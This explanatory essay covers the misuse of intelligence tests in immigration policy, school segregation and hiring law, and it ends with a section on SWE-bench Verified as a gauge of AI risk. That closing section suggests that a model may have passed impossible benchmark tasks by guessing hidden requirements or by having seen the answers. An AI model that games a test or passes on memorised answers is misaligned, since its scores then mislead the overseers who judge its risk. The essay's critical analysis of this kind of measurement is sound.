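In June 1923, Edwin Boring, a Harvard psychologist who had analyzed the army data, wrote in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* that "intelligence is what the tests test". He used this definition to keep his claims small. He noted that some competent army surgeons got low scores and that nobody doubted their value. Psychologists had once thought that scores stopped rising at about age sixteen, and the army results had corrected this to about fourteen. Boring compared this with height, which stops increasing at about twenty without worrying anyone.

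This concedes Lippmann's main point, that the number did not show a deficiency. Arnold-Forster nevertheless reads the article as an implicit answer to Lippmann. Boring said it was not a reply to Lippmann's "latest series", but by then he may have meant a second set of articles, from 1923.

Lippmann and Terman also argued about the share of recruits who got an A. Stoddard had announced that only 4½ percent of Americans could be considered talented, because that was the share of recruits with an A. Lippmann explained that the testers had set the time limits so that at most 5 percent of an average group could finish, since the army was looking for about that many officer candidates. He argued that more men would have earned an A if they had been given more time. Terman replied that 510 men had taken the test with both normal and double time, and their two sets of scores correlated at 0.965.

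Terman's figure shows that extra time left the men in almost the same order, but not how many of them would have passed a fixed mark, which was Lippmann's point. Lippmann was probably right, at least about Beta, because according to Warne and colleagues its designers shortened the time limits after finding that longer ones made the scores too high. The share of A men depended on a cut-off the army had chosen for its own needs, so it was not evidence of how much talent the country had.

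### Brigham reads the curve backwards

Carl Brigham, a Princeton psychologist who had worked on the army tests during the war, used their results to make an argument about immigration in *A Study of American Intelligence* (1923). He drew on the scores of about 81,000 native-born white men, 12,000 foreign-born men and 23,000 Black men, and thought that the size of this sample made the data a hundred times more reliable than any before it. A large sample reduces chance error, but it doesn't reduce an error that affects everyone in a group, such as the effect of never having taken a written test.

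In the foreword, Yerkes told "our law-makers" that the book contained facts and not opinions. Brigham's acknowledgments give reason to doubt this. Charles W. Gould, who had written a book in favor of "pure-bred races", had suggested the study, sponsored it and read every draft, and Brigham called him "mainly responsible for the whole work". For the chapters on race, Brigham relied on Gould's judgment and on two books, one of which was Madison Grant's *The Passing of the Great Race*. It ranked the supposedly Nordic peoples of northern Europe above the Alpine and Mediterranean peoples further south and east.

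The army had recorded how long each foreign-born man had lived in the United States. Brigham sorted the men into five groups by length of residence and found that those who had lived in the country longer scored higher. He captioned one chart "Apparently increasing average intelligence with increasing years of residence". In his conclusions, he described the same trend as a decline from earlier to later arrivals, and another caption reads "The decline of intelligence with each succeeding period of immigration".

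Both captions fit the same men. Nearly all of them took the tests within a year or so of each other, so for practical purposes:

years of residence = 1918 − year of arrival

Men who had been in the country longer had also arrived earlier, so the figures can't show whether living in America had raised their scores or whether each year's arrivals were less intelligent than the last. To separate the two, Brigham would have had to retest the same men some years later or compare the newcomers of 1918 with people tested when they landed in 1898, and he had neither kind of evidence. The official report had also suggested a third explanation, that successful immigrants were more likely to stay. Brigham took it seriously enough to compare emigration with immigration for fifteen countries.

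Brigham was more dismissive of the idea that newcomers found the tests strange. If the questions favored typically American situations, he wrote, so much the better, because this was America. Like Goddard before him, he had switched from treating the tests as a measure of intelligence to treating them as a measure of fitness for American life. He offered no evidence of how immigrants with low scores fared in America.

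Franz Boas, an anthropologist at Columbia, called Brigham's conclusion baseless in a magazine article that the Jewish news agency JTA excerpted. He argued that Italian families who had been in the country for twenty years had largely adopted its language and habits, while recent arrivals were facing tests "based on the experiences of American city life". The residence figures do not prove Boas right either, but his explanation relied only on a process anyone in New York could observe, while Brigham's required the inherited quality of Europe's emigrants to have fallen steadily for two decades.

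To compare races, Brigham estimated what share of each country's people was Nordic, Alpine or Mediterranean, which he admitted doing "as a novice in the field of anthropology". He then divided each country's recruits among the three races in those proportions. This method gave the men he counted as Nordic and the men he counted as Alpine the same average score within any one country, so the differences between his racial averages came entirely from differences between countries.

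He tried to rule out language as the explanation by excluding Nordics from English-speaking countries, and the remaining Nordics still scored higher than the other two races. But by his own account, large-scale immigration from southern and eastern Europe began around 1890, after the main Nordic waves, so the remaining Nordics had probably been in the country longer, on average, than the men he compared them with.

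### Bond on the Black recruits

Horace Mann Bond, the director of education at Langston University, reviewed Brigham's book for *The Crisis* in 1924. *Challenging Racist Assumptions*, from Facing History and Ourselves, reprints part of the review. Black recruits from northern states had scored higher than those from southern states, and Brigham said this was because the more intelligent had moved north. Bond called this "a very pretty explanation" and attributed the difference to better homes and, above all, better schools.

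That year Bond also compared Black recruits from the North with white recruits from the South. On Alpha, the typical Black recruit from Illinois or Ohio scored higher than the typical white recruit from Mississippi or Arkansas. Even if Brigham argued that able Black people had moved north, he would still have had to explain why white southerners did so badly, when most of them descended from the British settlers he ranked near the top.

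Bond overstated his case when he wrote that there was "only one obvious explanation", because people who migrate often do differ from those who stay. But he had evidence about schools, whereas Brigham was guessing about migrants. Bond cited an investigator at the University of Texas who had reported that Black children had 75 percent of the average intelligence of whites. Bond found that schools in the district studied spent $87 on each white child and $16 on each Black child.

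He called the tests a fundamental advance in many ways and did not want to abolish them. He objected to "certain methods of interpreting the results". Later critics have often been less careful to distinguish the tests from their interpretation.

### What Beta measured

In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), Stephen Jay Gould argued that it was ludicrous to think the army's Beta test measured intelligence, since its instructions must have left most recruits confused or terrified. Warne and colleagues went back to the army's reports and found that much of his account was wrong. Gould had written that many of the men who took Beta were recent immigrants who spoke no English. They estimated that 60 to 65 percent of those who took it were born in the United States, and that only 10 to 12 percent had arrived within the previous five years. The test's designers had also tried out the instructions repeatedly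 on soldiers and dropped some parts because too many men scored zero.

There is also decent evidence that Beta measured something like intelligence. Beta scores correlated 0.81 with Alpha and 0.73 with the Stanford-Binet, and officers tended to rate high scorers as better soldiers. Warne and colleagues gave Beta to 205 of their own students. The scores correlated 0.38 with the students' reports of their college admission test results and 0.14 with their grades, and the parts of the test agreed with one another rather poorly. This experiment is weak evidence about recruits in 1918, and the army's own correlations are stronger evidence. On the narrow question of whether Beta measured anything like intelligence, Warne and colleagues are probably right and Gould wrong.

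Correlations of this kind cannot detect the error that matters when one ranks nationalities. Suppose that unfamiliarity with pencil-and-paper tests costs every recruit from a certain country ten points:

recorded score = score with ordinary familiarity − 10

Suppose a test scores every man in a group ten points too low. The men stay in the same order, so within the group the test agrees with officers' ratings as well as it would have without the error, and an officer who uses it to choose among these men will choose just as well. But the group's average is also ten points too low, and anyone who compares it with another group's average will mistake the error for a difference in intelligence. To find such an error, psychologists have to check whether people from the two groups score equally when other evidence shows them to be equally able.

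The army's figures allow a rough comparison of this sort, using schooling in place of ability. Among men with a fourth-grade education, foreign-born whites scored slightly higher than native-born whites on both tests. Among those who had finished eighth grade, native-born whites led on Beta by 1.9 points out of 118. Warne and colleagues cite these figures to show that language was not much of a barrier. They may be right, though a fourth-grade education in Italy was not necessarily equivalent to one in Ohio. But the figures are a serious problem for Brigham, because the gap he attributed to race nearly disappears among men with equal schooling.

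Warne and colleagues also accept that the uneven sorting of recruits makes some comparisons "shaky at best", such as those between camps or between Alpha and Beta scores, but they think it did little harm to individual men's scores. Brigham's comparisons of nationality averages were also shaky, because he put Alpha and Beta on a single scale and the mix of the two tests differed between groups.

Brigham himself agreed with much of this in a 1930 article in the *Psychological Review*, six years after the quotas became law. He wrote that adding up the scores from different parts of the army tests had been a mistake, because the parts did not measure the same thing, and that tests in English were unfair to people who had grown up with another language. He concluded that existing tests could not be used to compare national or racial groups, and that his own book "was without foundation".

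### The quota laws

Congress passed two quota laws, a temporary one in 1921 and a permanent one in 1924. Yuill (2021), in *America must remain American*, gives the formulas, which set how many people of each nationality could enter in a year:

1921 quota = 3% of the foreign-born people of that nationality in the 1910 census

1924 quota = 2% of the foreign-born people of that nationality in the 1890 census

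The lower percentage by itself would have cut every quota by a third. Southern and eastern Europe lost most of their places because the quotas were now based on the population in 1890, before most immigrants from there had arrived. For instance, a nationality with 100,000 people in the country in 1890 and a million in 1910 would have gone from 30,000 places a year to 2,000. Italy's quota fell from about 42,000 to under 4,000. The 1924 act also shut out the Japanese, which Yuill considers more important in the long run than the discrimination among Europeans.

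Neither formula contains a test score, but historians and psychologists have argued for decades about whether the tests helped the act pass.

### Did Congress listen to the testers?

The psychologist Leon Kamin argued in 1974 that the army results had helped to bring about the 1924 act. Gould repeated the claim in 1981 and wrote that the debates in Congress continually invoked the army data. Two years later Snyderman and Herrnstein went through the record and found very little to support this. According to their findings, as quoted by Econlib, test results on immigrants came up briefly in the committee hearings, where members mostly ignored or criticized them. The results came up once in more than 600 pages of floor debate, where members criticized them again and nobody defended them. The committees did not call Goddard, Terman or Yerkes to testify.

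However, Rethinking Schools' *An Untold Story of Resistance* states that witnesses at the House hearings frequently referred to Brigham's book. Both accounts could be true, since readers may disagree about whether a handful of references is frequent or trivial. But Snyderman and Herrnstein's account is more specific, and it refutes Gould's claim about the debates.

The order of events also supports their view. Three Harvard graduates founded the Immigration Restriction League in 1894. American Heritage's *Genes, Brains, and Bunk* describes a federal commission that filed 42 volumes on immigration in 1910, seven years before the army tested anyone. The Senate passed the 1921 quotas by 78 votes to 1, two years before Brigham's book appeared. Yuill attributes that law mainly to fear of Bolshevism and of an influx of workers from postwar Europe. Trade unions wanted restriction to protect wages.

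The sponsors of the 1924 act did not need test scores to make a racial argument. *The Rise and Fall of the Immigration Act of 1924*, published by the Center for Immigration Studies, which favors lower immigration, quotes one sponsor, Senator David Reed. He thought the newer immigrants were "untrained in self-government" and wanted future ones to be "of the same races as those of us who are already here". Ordinary citizens were pressing for the same thing. The Congressional Record (1924) lists petitions from Minneapolis residents in favor of using the 1890 census, and one against it from a Bohemian fraternal association in St. Paul.

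In 1986 Steven Gelb and three colleagues replied that Snyderman and Herrnstein had read the history too selectively. They argued that leading testers belonged to the eugenics movement, and that the House immigration committee listened to eugenicists even if psychologists did not testify. Harry Laughlin is the most important figure in this argument. He ran the Eugenics Record Office on Long Island, and the committee had appointed him its "expert eugenics agent".

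Laughlin's main exhibit, which he put before the committee in November 1922, was a survey of 445 prisons, asylums and other public institutions. For each nationality he worked out an index:

index = 100 × (share of inmates ÷ share of the population)

He took a figure over 100 as a sign of bad heredity. This was poor evidence, if only because immigrants were mostly adults. For example, if all inmates were adults, and 90 percent of immigrants but only 60 percent of the whole population were adults, the immigrants' index would be 100 × 90/60, or 150, even if immigrant adults were no more likely than other adults to end up in an institution.

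Laughlin's survey counted inmates and did not draw on Alpha or Beta. If it swayed the committee, that supports the view that the act was a victory for eugenics. Science for the People's *A History of Eugenics in the Class Struggle* calls the act perhaps the movement's key triumph. The survey's influence would give much less support to the claim that intelligence tests changed the law.

The tests may have had an effect outside Congress, where nobody kept a record. Facing History and Ourselves' *Racism and Intelligence Test Scores* quotes Henry Fairfield Osborn, the president of the American Museum of Natural History, who concluded from the army results that some European peoples whom Americans had thought perhaps more intelligent than themselves were "far inferior". The choice of the 1890 census also came after Brigham's book, and it disadvantaged the nationalities he had ranked lowest. The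 scores plausibly made restriction look respectable to people who already wanted it, but Congress would almost certainly have restricted immigration without the scores.

Brigham wrote in 1923 that even if all immigration stopped, "the decline of American intelligence would still be inevitable", and that it was more important to keep what he called defective strains already in the country from spreading. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Inventing the SAT*, he thought part of the solution was to test the nation's young people and reward those with the best heredity.

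## Intelligence tests in segregated schools and in court

Schools were testing young people well before Brigham proposed it. In *The Measurement of Intelligence*, Terman (1916) recommended a mental examination of less than an hour for every child who was failing or in danger of failing. Between a third and a half of American pupils were behind the expected grade, and he estimated that schools spent more than a tenth of their budgets on teaching the same lessons twice. He wanted schools to fit the work to the child. Pupils with IQs between 80 and 90, about 15 percent of enrollment, would take a slower course in parallel classes. Those he classed as feebleminded would go into special classes and, by adolescence, into the custody of the state.

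Binet had wanted special classes to help children catch up, but Terman treated the score as a forecast. He wrote that no amount of schooling would ever make two Portuguese brothers, with IQs of 77 and 78, intelligent voters. One brother had taken the test in four successive years and always scored between 75 and 80. His score was stable while he got the same kind of schooling, but that doesn't show how he would have scored with a different kind.

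Terman then wrote that the brothers' level of intelligence was "very, very common" among Mexican, Indian and Black families, and that the brothers' dullness "seems to be racial". He predicted that experiments would find enormous racial differences that no teaching could remove. Without waiting for those experiments, he recommended that "children of this group should be segregated in special classes" and taught practical work. By "this group" he meant low scorers of any race, so he was not proposing racially separate schools, though he plainly expected some races to fill the classes. He also described a professor's son with an IQ of 75 and advised taking him out of school too, but did not generalize from him to other professors' children.

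### Who went where, and why

In 1920 Terman, Yerkes and others adapted the army's group tests for schools, so that a teacher could test a whole class at once. In a federal survey of 215 cities in the mid-1920s, nearly two thirds reported using intelligence tests to sort elementary pupils into classes of similar ability, a practice now called tracking. The historian Paul Chapman argues in *Schools as Sorters* (1988) that schools with growing and more varied enrollments wanted to sort pupils anyway, and that the tests gave them an efficient way to do it. If so, the tests probably affected which class a child was placed in more than whether schools had such classes.

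Test scores caused racial segregation, rather than only being used to defend it, if a higher score would have sent a child to a different school. For Asian American children in California, it usually would not have. State law had allowed districts to run separate schools for Chinese children since 1885, twenty years before Binet's test, and the legislature added Japanese children in 1921.

Stanford researchers gave thousands of intelligence and personality tests to Chinese American and Japanese American pupils between 1920 and 1935. According to Palter's *Testing for Race* (2014), Terman, who directed most of this work, favored racial restrictions on immigration, but his largest funder was the Japanese Association of America, and several of his students hoped the results would help end school segregation. In one of the studies, published in 1926, Marvin Darsie found that Japanese American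 children scored about ten points below white children on the Stanford-Binet, which depends heavily on English, but about the same on the army's Beta test. Palter concludes that the projects failed to change policy, partly because they reinforced the belief in racial hierarchies of intelligence. A simpler reason is that the law on school segregation didn't depend on test scores, so good scores couldn't undo it.

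Many districts in the Southwest ran separate "Mexican schools", usually on the grounds that the children needed to learn English first. In *Mendez v. Westminster* (1946), Mexican American families sued four districts in Orange County, California, on behalf of about 5,000 children. The districts said they placed pupils by testing their English. Judge Paul McCormick called the tests "hasty, superficial and not reliable" and found that officials had sometimes relied largely on a child's surname. The tests measured English rather than intelligence, and the districts used them as a pretext for segregating the children.

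In other places, the scores did determine which classes children were placed in. In *Diana v. State Board of Education* (1970), nine Mexican American children from Monterey County challenged their placement in classes for the mentally retarded, which was based on IQ tests in English. When a bilingual psychologist retested them, they gained about 15 points on average, and seven of the nine scored above the cut-off. California agreed to test children in their own language. The educator George Sánchez had warned in 1934 that the tests' norms did not fit Mexican American children.

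### Savannah, 1963

The Supreme Court held in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954) that segregated public schools are unconstitutional. Nine years later, no Black child in Savannah, Georgia, attended a white school, although roughly two fifths of the district's pupils were Black. Black families sued in *Stell v. Savannah-Chatham County Board of Education*, and a group of white families joined the case to defend segregation. Their witnesses included Henry Garrett, a former president of the American Psychological Association, and Travis Osborne, a psychologist who had studied scores from Savannah's schools. Black pupils averaged roughly twenty IQ points below white pupils, and the witnesses said that the gap was largely innate. The plaintiffs' lawyers objected that this testimony was irrelevant and called no witnesses to rebut it.

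Judge Frank Scarlett accepted the evidence. He reasoned that *Brown* rested on a factual finding that segregation harms Black children, so a court that heard different facts could reach a different result.

His conclusion would not have followed even if every figure had been right. The two groups' scores overlapped, so a district that sorted pupils by score would have put many Black and white children in the same classes. Scarlett answered that even the ablest Black children should stay in Black schools, because moving them would cut them off from their own group. By that reasoning, no score could get a Black child into a white school. Savannah had already assigned pupils by race, and the scores were used to defend that decision.

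The federal appeals court ordered the district to start desegregating while the case went on, and nineteen Black pupils entered two white high schools that September. In 1964 the appeals court reversed Scarlett's ruling. Judge Griffin Bell wrote that a lower court has to follow *Brown* even if it thinks the Supreme Court got its facts wrong, so he did not have to decide what the tests measured. He added that a district could assign individual pupils by intelligence or achievement if it did so uniformly and race played no part.

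### Washington's tracks

Washington, D.C., had a system like that, at least on paper. Its superintendent, Carl Hansen, had introduced tracks soon after the city desegregated, and high schools had four, from honors down to a basic track for pupils classed as slow learners. Julius Hobson, a civil rights activist, sued in *Hobson v. Hansen*. About nine in ten of the city's pupils were Black by then, so much of the evidence concerned poverty as well as race. Schools in poor neighborhoods put far more children in the lower tracks, and some offered no honors track.

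The most damaging evidence came from the district itself. In 1965 Hansen had psychologists re-examine 1,272 pupils in the lowest track or about to enter it, and they found that 820 did not belong there. Yet few pupils changed tracks. Judge Skelly Wright also noted that the test publishers had set their norms mostly on white middle-class children. In 1967 he struck the system down because it sorted children by influences "which have nothing to do with innate ability".

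Wright's standard seems wrong for most school decisions. A teacher forming a reading group needs to know how well the children read now, and their innate ability hardly matters. The standard makes sense only because Washington's tracks were close to permanent. A school that puts a seven-year-old on a course leading to unskilled work is predicting what the child can ever learn, and a current score cannot establish that. In 1969 the appeals court read Wright's ruling narrowly and left the district free to group pupils by ability in other ways.

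### Why two judges disagreed about the same tests

In 1971 the families of several Black children in San Francisco sued Wilson Riles, California's superintendent of schools. The children were in classes for the "educable mentally retarded", which had an IQ cut-off of about 75. Black psychologists had retested them, rewording some questions and taking time to put them at ease, and every child scored above the cut-off. Because of the rewording, the test's norms no longer applied to the new scores, but the scores had changed enough to justify doubting the first ones.

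That case, *Larry P. v. Riles*, grew to cover the whole state. In 1980 another federal court decided a similar one from Chicago, *PASE v. Hannon*, which a group called Parents in Action on Special Education had brought. The enrollment figures in the two cases were:

| | Black share of all pupils | Black share of the special classes | Black child's chance of placement, compared with other children |
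|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, early 1970s | 28.5% | 66% | 4.9 times |
| California, 1968–69 | 9% | 27% | 3.7 times |
| Chicago, about 1980 | 62% | 82% | 2.8 times |

The last column follows from the other two. In Chicago, for example, it is (82 ÷ 62) ÷ (18 ÷ 38).

Judge Robert Peckham ruled against California in 1979. The state had argued that poverty caused more mild retardation among Black children. He replied that poverty should then have produced a similar excess of Black children in the classes for severely retarded children, and it had not. This reply is weaker than it sounds, because severe retardation more often has a specific medical cause. His argument about validation was better. Federal rules required schools to validate a test for the specific purpose it served, and California's evidence showed mainly that IQ scores predict school marks. This did not show that a child would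 do better in the special classes, which taught little ordinary schoolwork and which Peckham called dead ends. He also observed that test makers had balanced their questions so that boys and girls averaged the same, but had not done the same for racial groups.

Peckham barred California from using IQ tests to place Black children in these classes without the court's permission, and the appeals court upheld the ban under the federal statutes. The state had already suspended the tests for such placements in 1975, but two years later Black children were still about 25 percent of the pupils in the classes, compared with 10 percent of all pupils. Some of them had entered before the suspension, but the figures still suggest that teachers, who decided which children to refer, had done much of the sorting.

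In Chicago, Judge John Grady went through the tests himself, question by question, and printed the questions in his opinion. He thought eight items on the Wechsler children's tests and one on the Stanford-Binet were biased or suspect. For the Stanford-Binet item, children had to pick the prettier of two faces, a task Terman had used in 1916. For one of the Wechsler items, they had to say what to do if a much smaller child starts a fight. Grady upheld the tests. He concluded that nine doubtful items could not have caused many wrong placements, especially since a psychologist and a staff conference also considered each child.

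Reading a test's questions is a poor way to look for bias. In 1979, Frank Miele analyzed children's answers and found that the item about the smaller child was, if anything, relatively easier for Black children than for white children. A test with no offensive questions can still give one group scores that are too low, as the army tests may have done.

Peckham put the burden of proof on the state, which could not show that the tests were valid for placing Black children. Grady put it on the parents, who did not persuade him that the questions were biased. Peckham also thought that the score usually settled a placement, whatever else was in the file, while Grady trusted the psychologists to override a misleading score.

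Peckham was right to put the burden of proof on the school, because the school makes the decision and can collect the evidence. But neither judge had much evidence of how similar children did in special and ordinary classes. A National Academy of Sciences panel, whose 1982 report Samuel Messick co-edited, made this the central question. It argued that unequal proportions are wrong when the assessment is invalid or the class a child enters is no good, but not in themselves.

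### The children whom teachers overlooked

Intelligence tests can also correct teachers' judgment, a use Terman emphasized. Among a thousand unselected children, he found 54 with IQs from 120 to 140. Most were a year or two ahead in school, but about a third were in the normal grade for their age or behind it. He thought schools seriously harmed such children by "putting on the brakes".

The best modern evidence comes from a study of a large Florida school district by the economists David Card and Laura Giuliano. To enter the gifted program, a child needed an IQ of 130, or 116 if they came from a low-income family or were still learning English. Until 2005, a child usually took the IQ test only if a parent or teacher suggested it. The district then began giving every second-grader a short nonverbal test, and psychologists gave the full IQ test to those who did well. The IQ needed for entry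 stayed the same. In a 2015 working paper, Card and Giuliano report that the share of disadvantaged children in the program rose by 180 percent, with increases of 130 percent for Hispanic children and 80 percent for Black children. When the district cut back the screening to save money, the gains largely disappeared.

This is strong evidence that parents and teachers had been overlooking children who met the standard. Card and Giuliano had also studied whether the program helped such children. They compared children just above the IQ cut-offs with children just below, and found that entering a gifted class made no difference to reading or mathematics scores a year later. The classes had spare seats, which schools gave to the pupils with the best marks on the previous year's state tests. Those children did gain, especially the Black and Hispanic ones, by about half a standard deviation. The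 achievement test was therefore a better guide than the IQ test to who would benefit from the class.

### Tests for the job

Employers also based decisions on general intelligence tests, a practice the Supreme Court considered in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). At the company's plant in Draper, North Carolina, 14 of the 95 employees were Black. Until shortly before the lawsuit, all 14 worked in the labor department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other department. On July 2, 1965, the day the employment provisions of the Civil Rights Act took effect, the company added two tests to its requirements for better jobs. They were a test of mechanical comprehension and the Wonderlic, a twelve-minute intelligence test adapted from the work of Arthur Otis. Otis was a student of Terman's, and his methods had also shaped the army's Alpha test.

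The company set the cut-off at the national median for high-school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed. It had not studied whether the scores predicted job performance, and a vice president testified that the company thought its requirements would improve the quality of the workforce. White employees hired before the requirements existed were doing the same jobs well. The Court ruled unanimously for the Black employees. It accepted that the company may have meant no harm, but held that a test that disproportionately excludes a group must measure "the person for the job and not the person in the abstract".

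Four federal agencies turned this into detailed rules in 1978, the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. As a rule of thumb, regulators take a test to have an adverse impact if:

pass rate of one group ÷ pass rate of the highest-scoring group < 0.8

In a case that the *Griggs* opinion mentions, 58 percent of white candidates and 6 percent of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included the two Duke Power used, a ratio of about 0.10. An employer whose test has too low a ratio can defend it by showing that scores correlate with job performance, that the test samples the job itself (as a typing test does for a typist), or that it measures a trait important to the job. In 1991 Congress wrote the employer's duty to justify such practices into the statute. Once a worker proves that a practice has a disparate impact, meaning that it harms one group more than others, the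 employer must show that it is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". The worker can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative with less impact.

General ability tests do better by this standard than Duke Power's conduct might suggest. In 2022 the psychologist Paul Sackett and colleagues reanalyzed decades of studies and estimated that scores on these tests correlate about 0.31 with job performance, lower than the 0.51 psychologists had long used. Even the lower figure gives an employer some reason to expect such a test to help predict performance. But it is an average over many jobs and doesn't justify any particular cut-off score. The same analysis estimated a higher correlation, 0.42, for structured interviews.

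### The federal rules in 2026

The Trump administration is now dismantling the Guidelines. A 2025 executive order told agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), to give disparate-impact cases low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). The Justice Department went further in June 2026, when its Office of Legal Counsel issued *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), which declares the Guidelines unlawful and treats aptitude tests as "presumptively job-related". Under the opinion, an employer would need to show only that a test rationally serves a valid business purpose.

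The Office of Legal Counsel mainly argues that nearly every hiring practice affects some group more than another, so employers who fear lawsuits will adjust their decisions by race to even out the numbers. New Haven, Connecticut, did this when it threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that this was discrimination. The Office also counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for the first kind of evidence alone, which is a lot to ask of a small firm.

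Still, the proposed standard goes too far. A belief that a test would improve the workforce is a rational business purpose, and Duke Power had only that belief. The company might still have lost, because the opinion allows liability where intentional discrimination looks likely, and the date it introduced the tests was suspicious. But the workers would have had to win on the company's motive, and it would hardly have mattered whether the test predicted anything about the job. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* reports that former agency leaders object to the new presumption and fault the opinion for relying on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined.

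OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has already removed the Guidelines from its own regulations, but it still requires hiring practices to be job-related and based on a sound analysis of the job. In *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, NT Lakis dates the change to July 31 and expects little practical effect on private employers.

For private employers, the EEOC planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 withdrawing its interpretive guidelines, effective January 2027, according to the law firm Ogletree. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has sent a withdrawal of decades-old hiring guidelines, apparently the same ones, to the White House for review. The duty to keep records of how hiring tests affect different groups is changing more slowly. DirectEmployers (2026) notes that in June the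 government renewed its approval for that record-keeping until 2029, though the EEOC has since proposed to end it.

The 1991 statute remains in force. Workers can still sue, states can enforce their own laws, and an employer whose test has a disparate impact must still show that it fits the job. Burrows (2026), who chaired the EEOC under the previous administration, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the same requirement covers software that scores résumés. Employers would lose the official method of proving that a test fits the job, and Ogletree considers it an open question whether judges will keep using that method once the Guidelines are gone. The firm advises employers to keep their validation records.

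## SWE-bench Verified: a coding benchmark used as a measure of risk

SWE-bench tests a sample of a programmer's work, much as a typing test samples a typist's. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected 2,294 real problems from 12 popular Python projects and had language models try to fix them. They wanted a hard, realistic test of what models could do, to guide the development of better ones. Claude 2, the best model they tested, fixed 1.96 percent of the problems. Less than a year later, OpenAI was using a cleaned-up version to help assess how dangerous its models might be.

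### How one task works

The 12 projects keep their code on GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss software. A user who finds a bug posts a description of it, called an issue. Somebody who fixes the bug submits the new code as a pull request, usually with tests, which are short programs that run the code and check the result. The project's maintainers then merge the change into the code or send it back. To make a task, Jimenez and colleagues took a pull request that had resolved an issue and retrieved the code from before the fix. The model gets that code and the text of the issue, but not the tests.

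OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from SymPy, a library for doing algebra. A user reported that the function kernS, which turns text into a formula, crashed on the text "(2*x)/(x-1)". According to the error message, the function had used a variable before giving it a value. A model has to find the function among the project's files, work out why this input leaves the variable without a value, and fix the code. The scoring program then runs a hidden test that gives kernS the same text and checks that it returns 2x/(x − 1). It also runs older tests that passed before the human fix, to check that the model broke nothing else. The model gets credit only if every test passes, and nobody reads its code.

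Other tasks were unfair. In one, a user pointed out that a function ignored one of its settings and asked whether this was a mistake. The project's programmers decided to phase the setting out and show a warning, and the hidden test passed only if the model's warning matched theirs word for word. They had settled on the wording in a discussion the model couldn't see.

OpenAI and the benchmark's authors hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 tasks for vague issue descriptions and for tests that would reject valid solutions. Three reviewers rated each task, and one serious objection from any of them was enough to remove it. This removed 68.3 percent of the tasks, and OpenAI admitted that the filter was probably too strict. From the remaining 540 or so, it kept as many of the longer tasks as it could and chose the rest at random, for a total of 500. This set is called SWE-bench Verified.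 The reviewers estimated that only 45 of its tasks would take an experienced programmer more than an hour.

OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 16 percent of the original tasks and 33.2 percent of the new set. Some of the increase came from dropping harder tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty. Many of the discarded tasks were therefore probably close to impossible.

### From a score to a level of risk

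OpenAI cleaned up the benchmark for its Preparedness Framework, the policy under which it tracks whether its models could cause catastrophic harm. The Framework's categories of risk included model autonomy, the ability to act without human direction, and OpenAI considered software engineering a key component of the Medium level in that category. The connection is plausible, since a model would probably need to write and repair software to run a long project by itself. But a good deal has to be true before a score on Python bugs supports a claim about risk. Written out in the way Michael Kane recommended for tests, the argument is roughly:

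1. A change that passes the hidden tests fixes the issue, and a change that fails them does not.
2. The model worked out the fix and did not remember it.
3. The model would do about as well in other projects, in other programming languages and on longer jobs.
4. A model that can do such jobs from a written description can also plan and finish a project that nobody has described for it.
5. A model with that ability could do serious harm, given the access people will give it and the safeguards around it.
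6. At some particular score, the harm becomes likely enough to justify a higher risk level.

The 2024 review dealt almost entirely with whether the tests marked answers correctly. OpenAI also warned that models trained on internet text had probably seen some of the tasks, and that SWE-bench covered only a narrow part of the Medium level and needed to be used with other evaluations. It named no cut-off score. The score could therefore contribute to the judgment of risk level, which people at OpenAI made partly on other grounds, but could not determine it alone.

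Underrating a model is the worse mistake when deciding on safeguards, whereas a company choosing a coding assistant loses most by overrating one. This is why OpenAI worked hard to remove impossible tasks. A poor scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, can also make a model look weaker than it is. OpenAI noted that GPT-4 solved 2.7 percent of an easier subset with one scaffold and 28.3 percent with another. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page from a research group that runs the benchmark itself, reports that scores for the same models improved significantly in February 2026 after the group upgraded its scaffold and test environments and changed its limits on how much text a model could process.

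### The 2026 audit

The best score on Verified was 74.9 percent by about August 2025 and rose only to 80.9 percent over the next six months. This looked like saturation, the point at which leading models score so high that a benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. At least six engineers had reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not reliably solve in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the tasks, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. In one task, the tests called a new function named get_annotation, which the task description never mentioned, so a model that fixed the problem but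 chose another name failed. In another, the tests covered three bugs but the description covered only one.

The figure of 59.4 percent applies only to tasks that o3 found hard. For the benchmark as a whole it gives a minimum:

0.594 × 138 ≈ 82 flawed tasks, and 82 ÷ 500 = 16.4%

Epoch AI earlier put the error rate at 5 to 10 percent. It now labels the benchmark "Flawed" as part of a program of benchmark reviews that Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* in October.

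If nobody could honestly pass the 82 flawed tasks, the highest honest score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6 percent. A buyers' guide from Digital Applied (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 88.6 percent in June, which is 443 tasks, and puts the top score at about 95 percent. On these figures, Opus 4.8 passed at least 25 of the flawed tasks. The engineers called those tasks "extremely difficult or impossible," so the model may have passed some by guessing the hidden requirements, and it may also have seen the answers.

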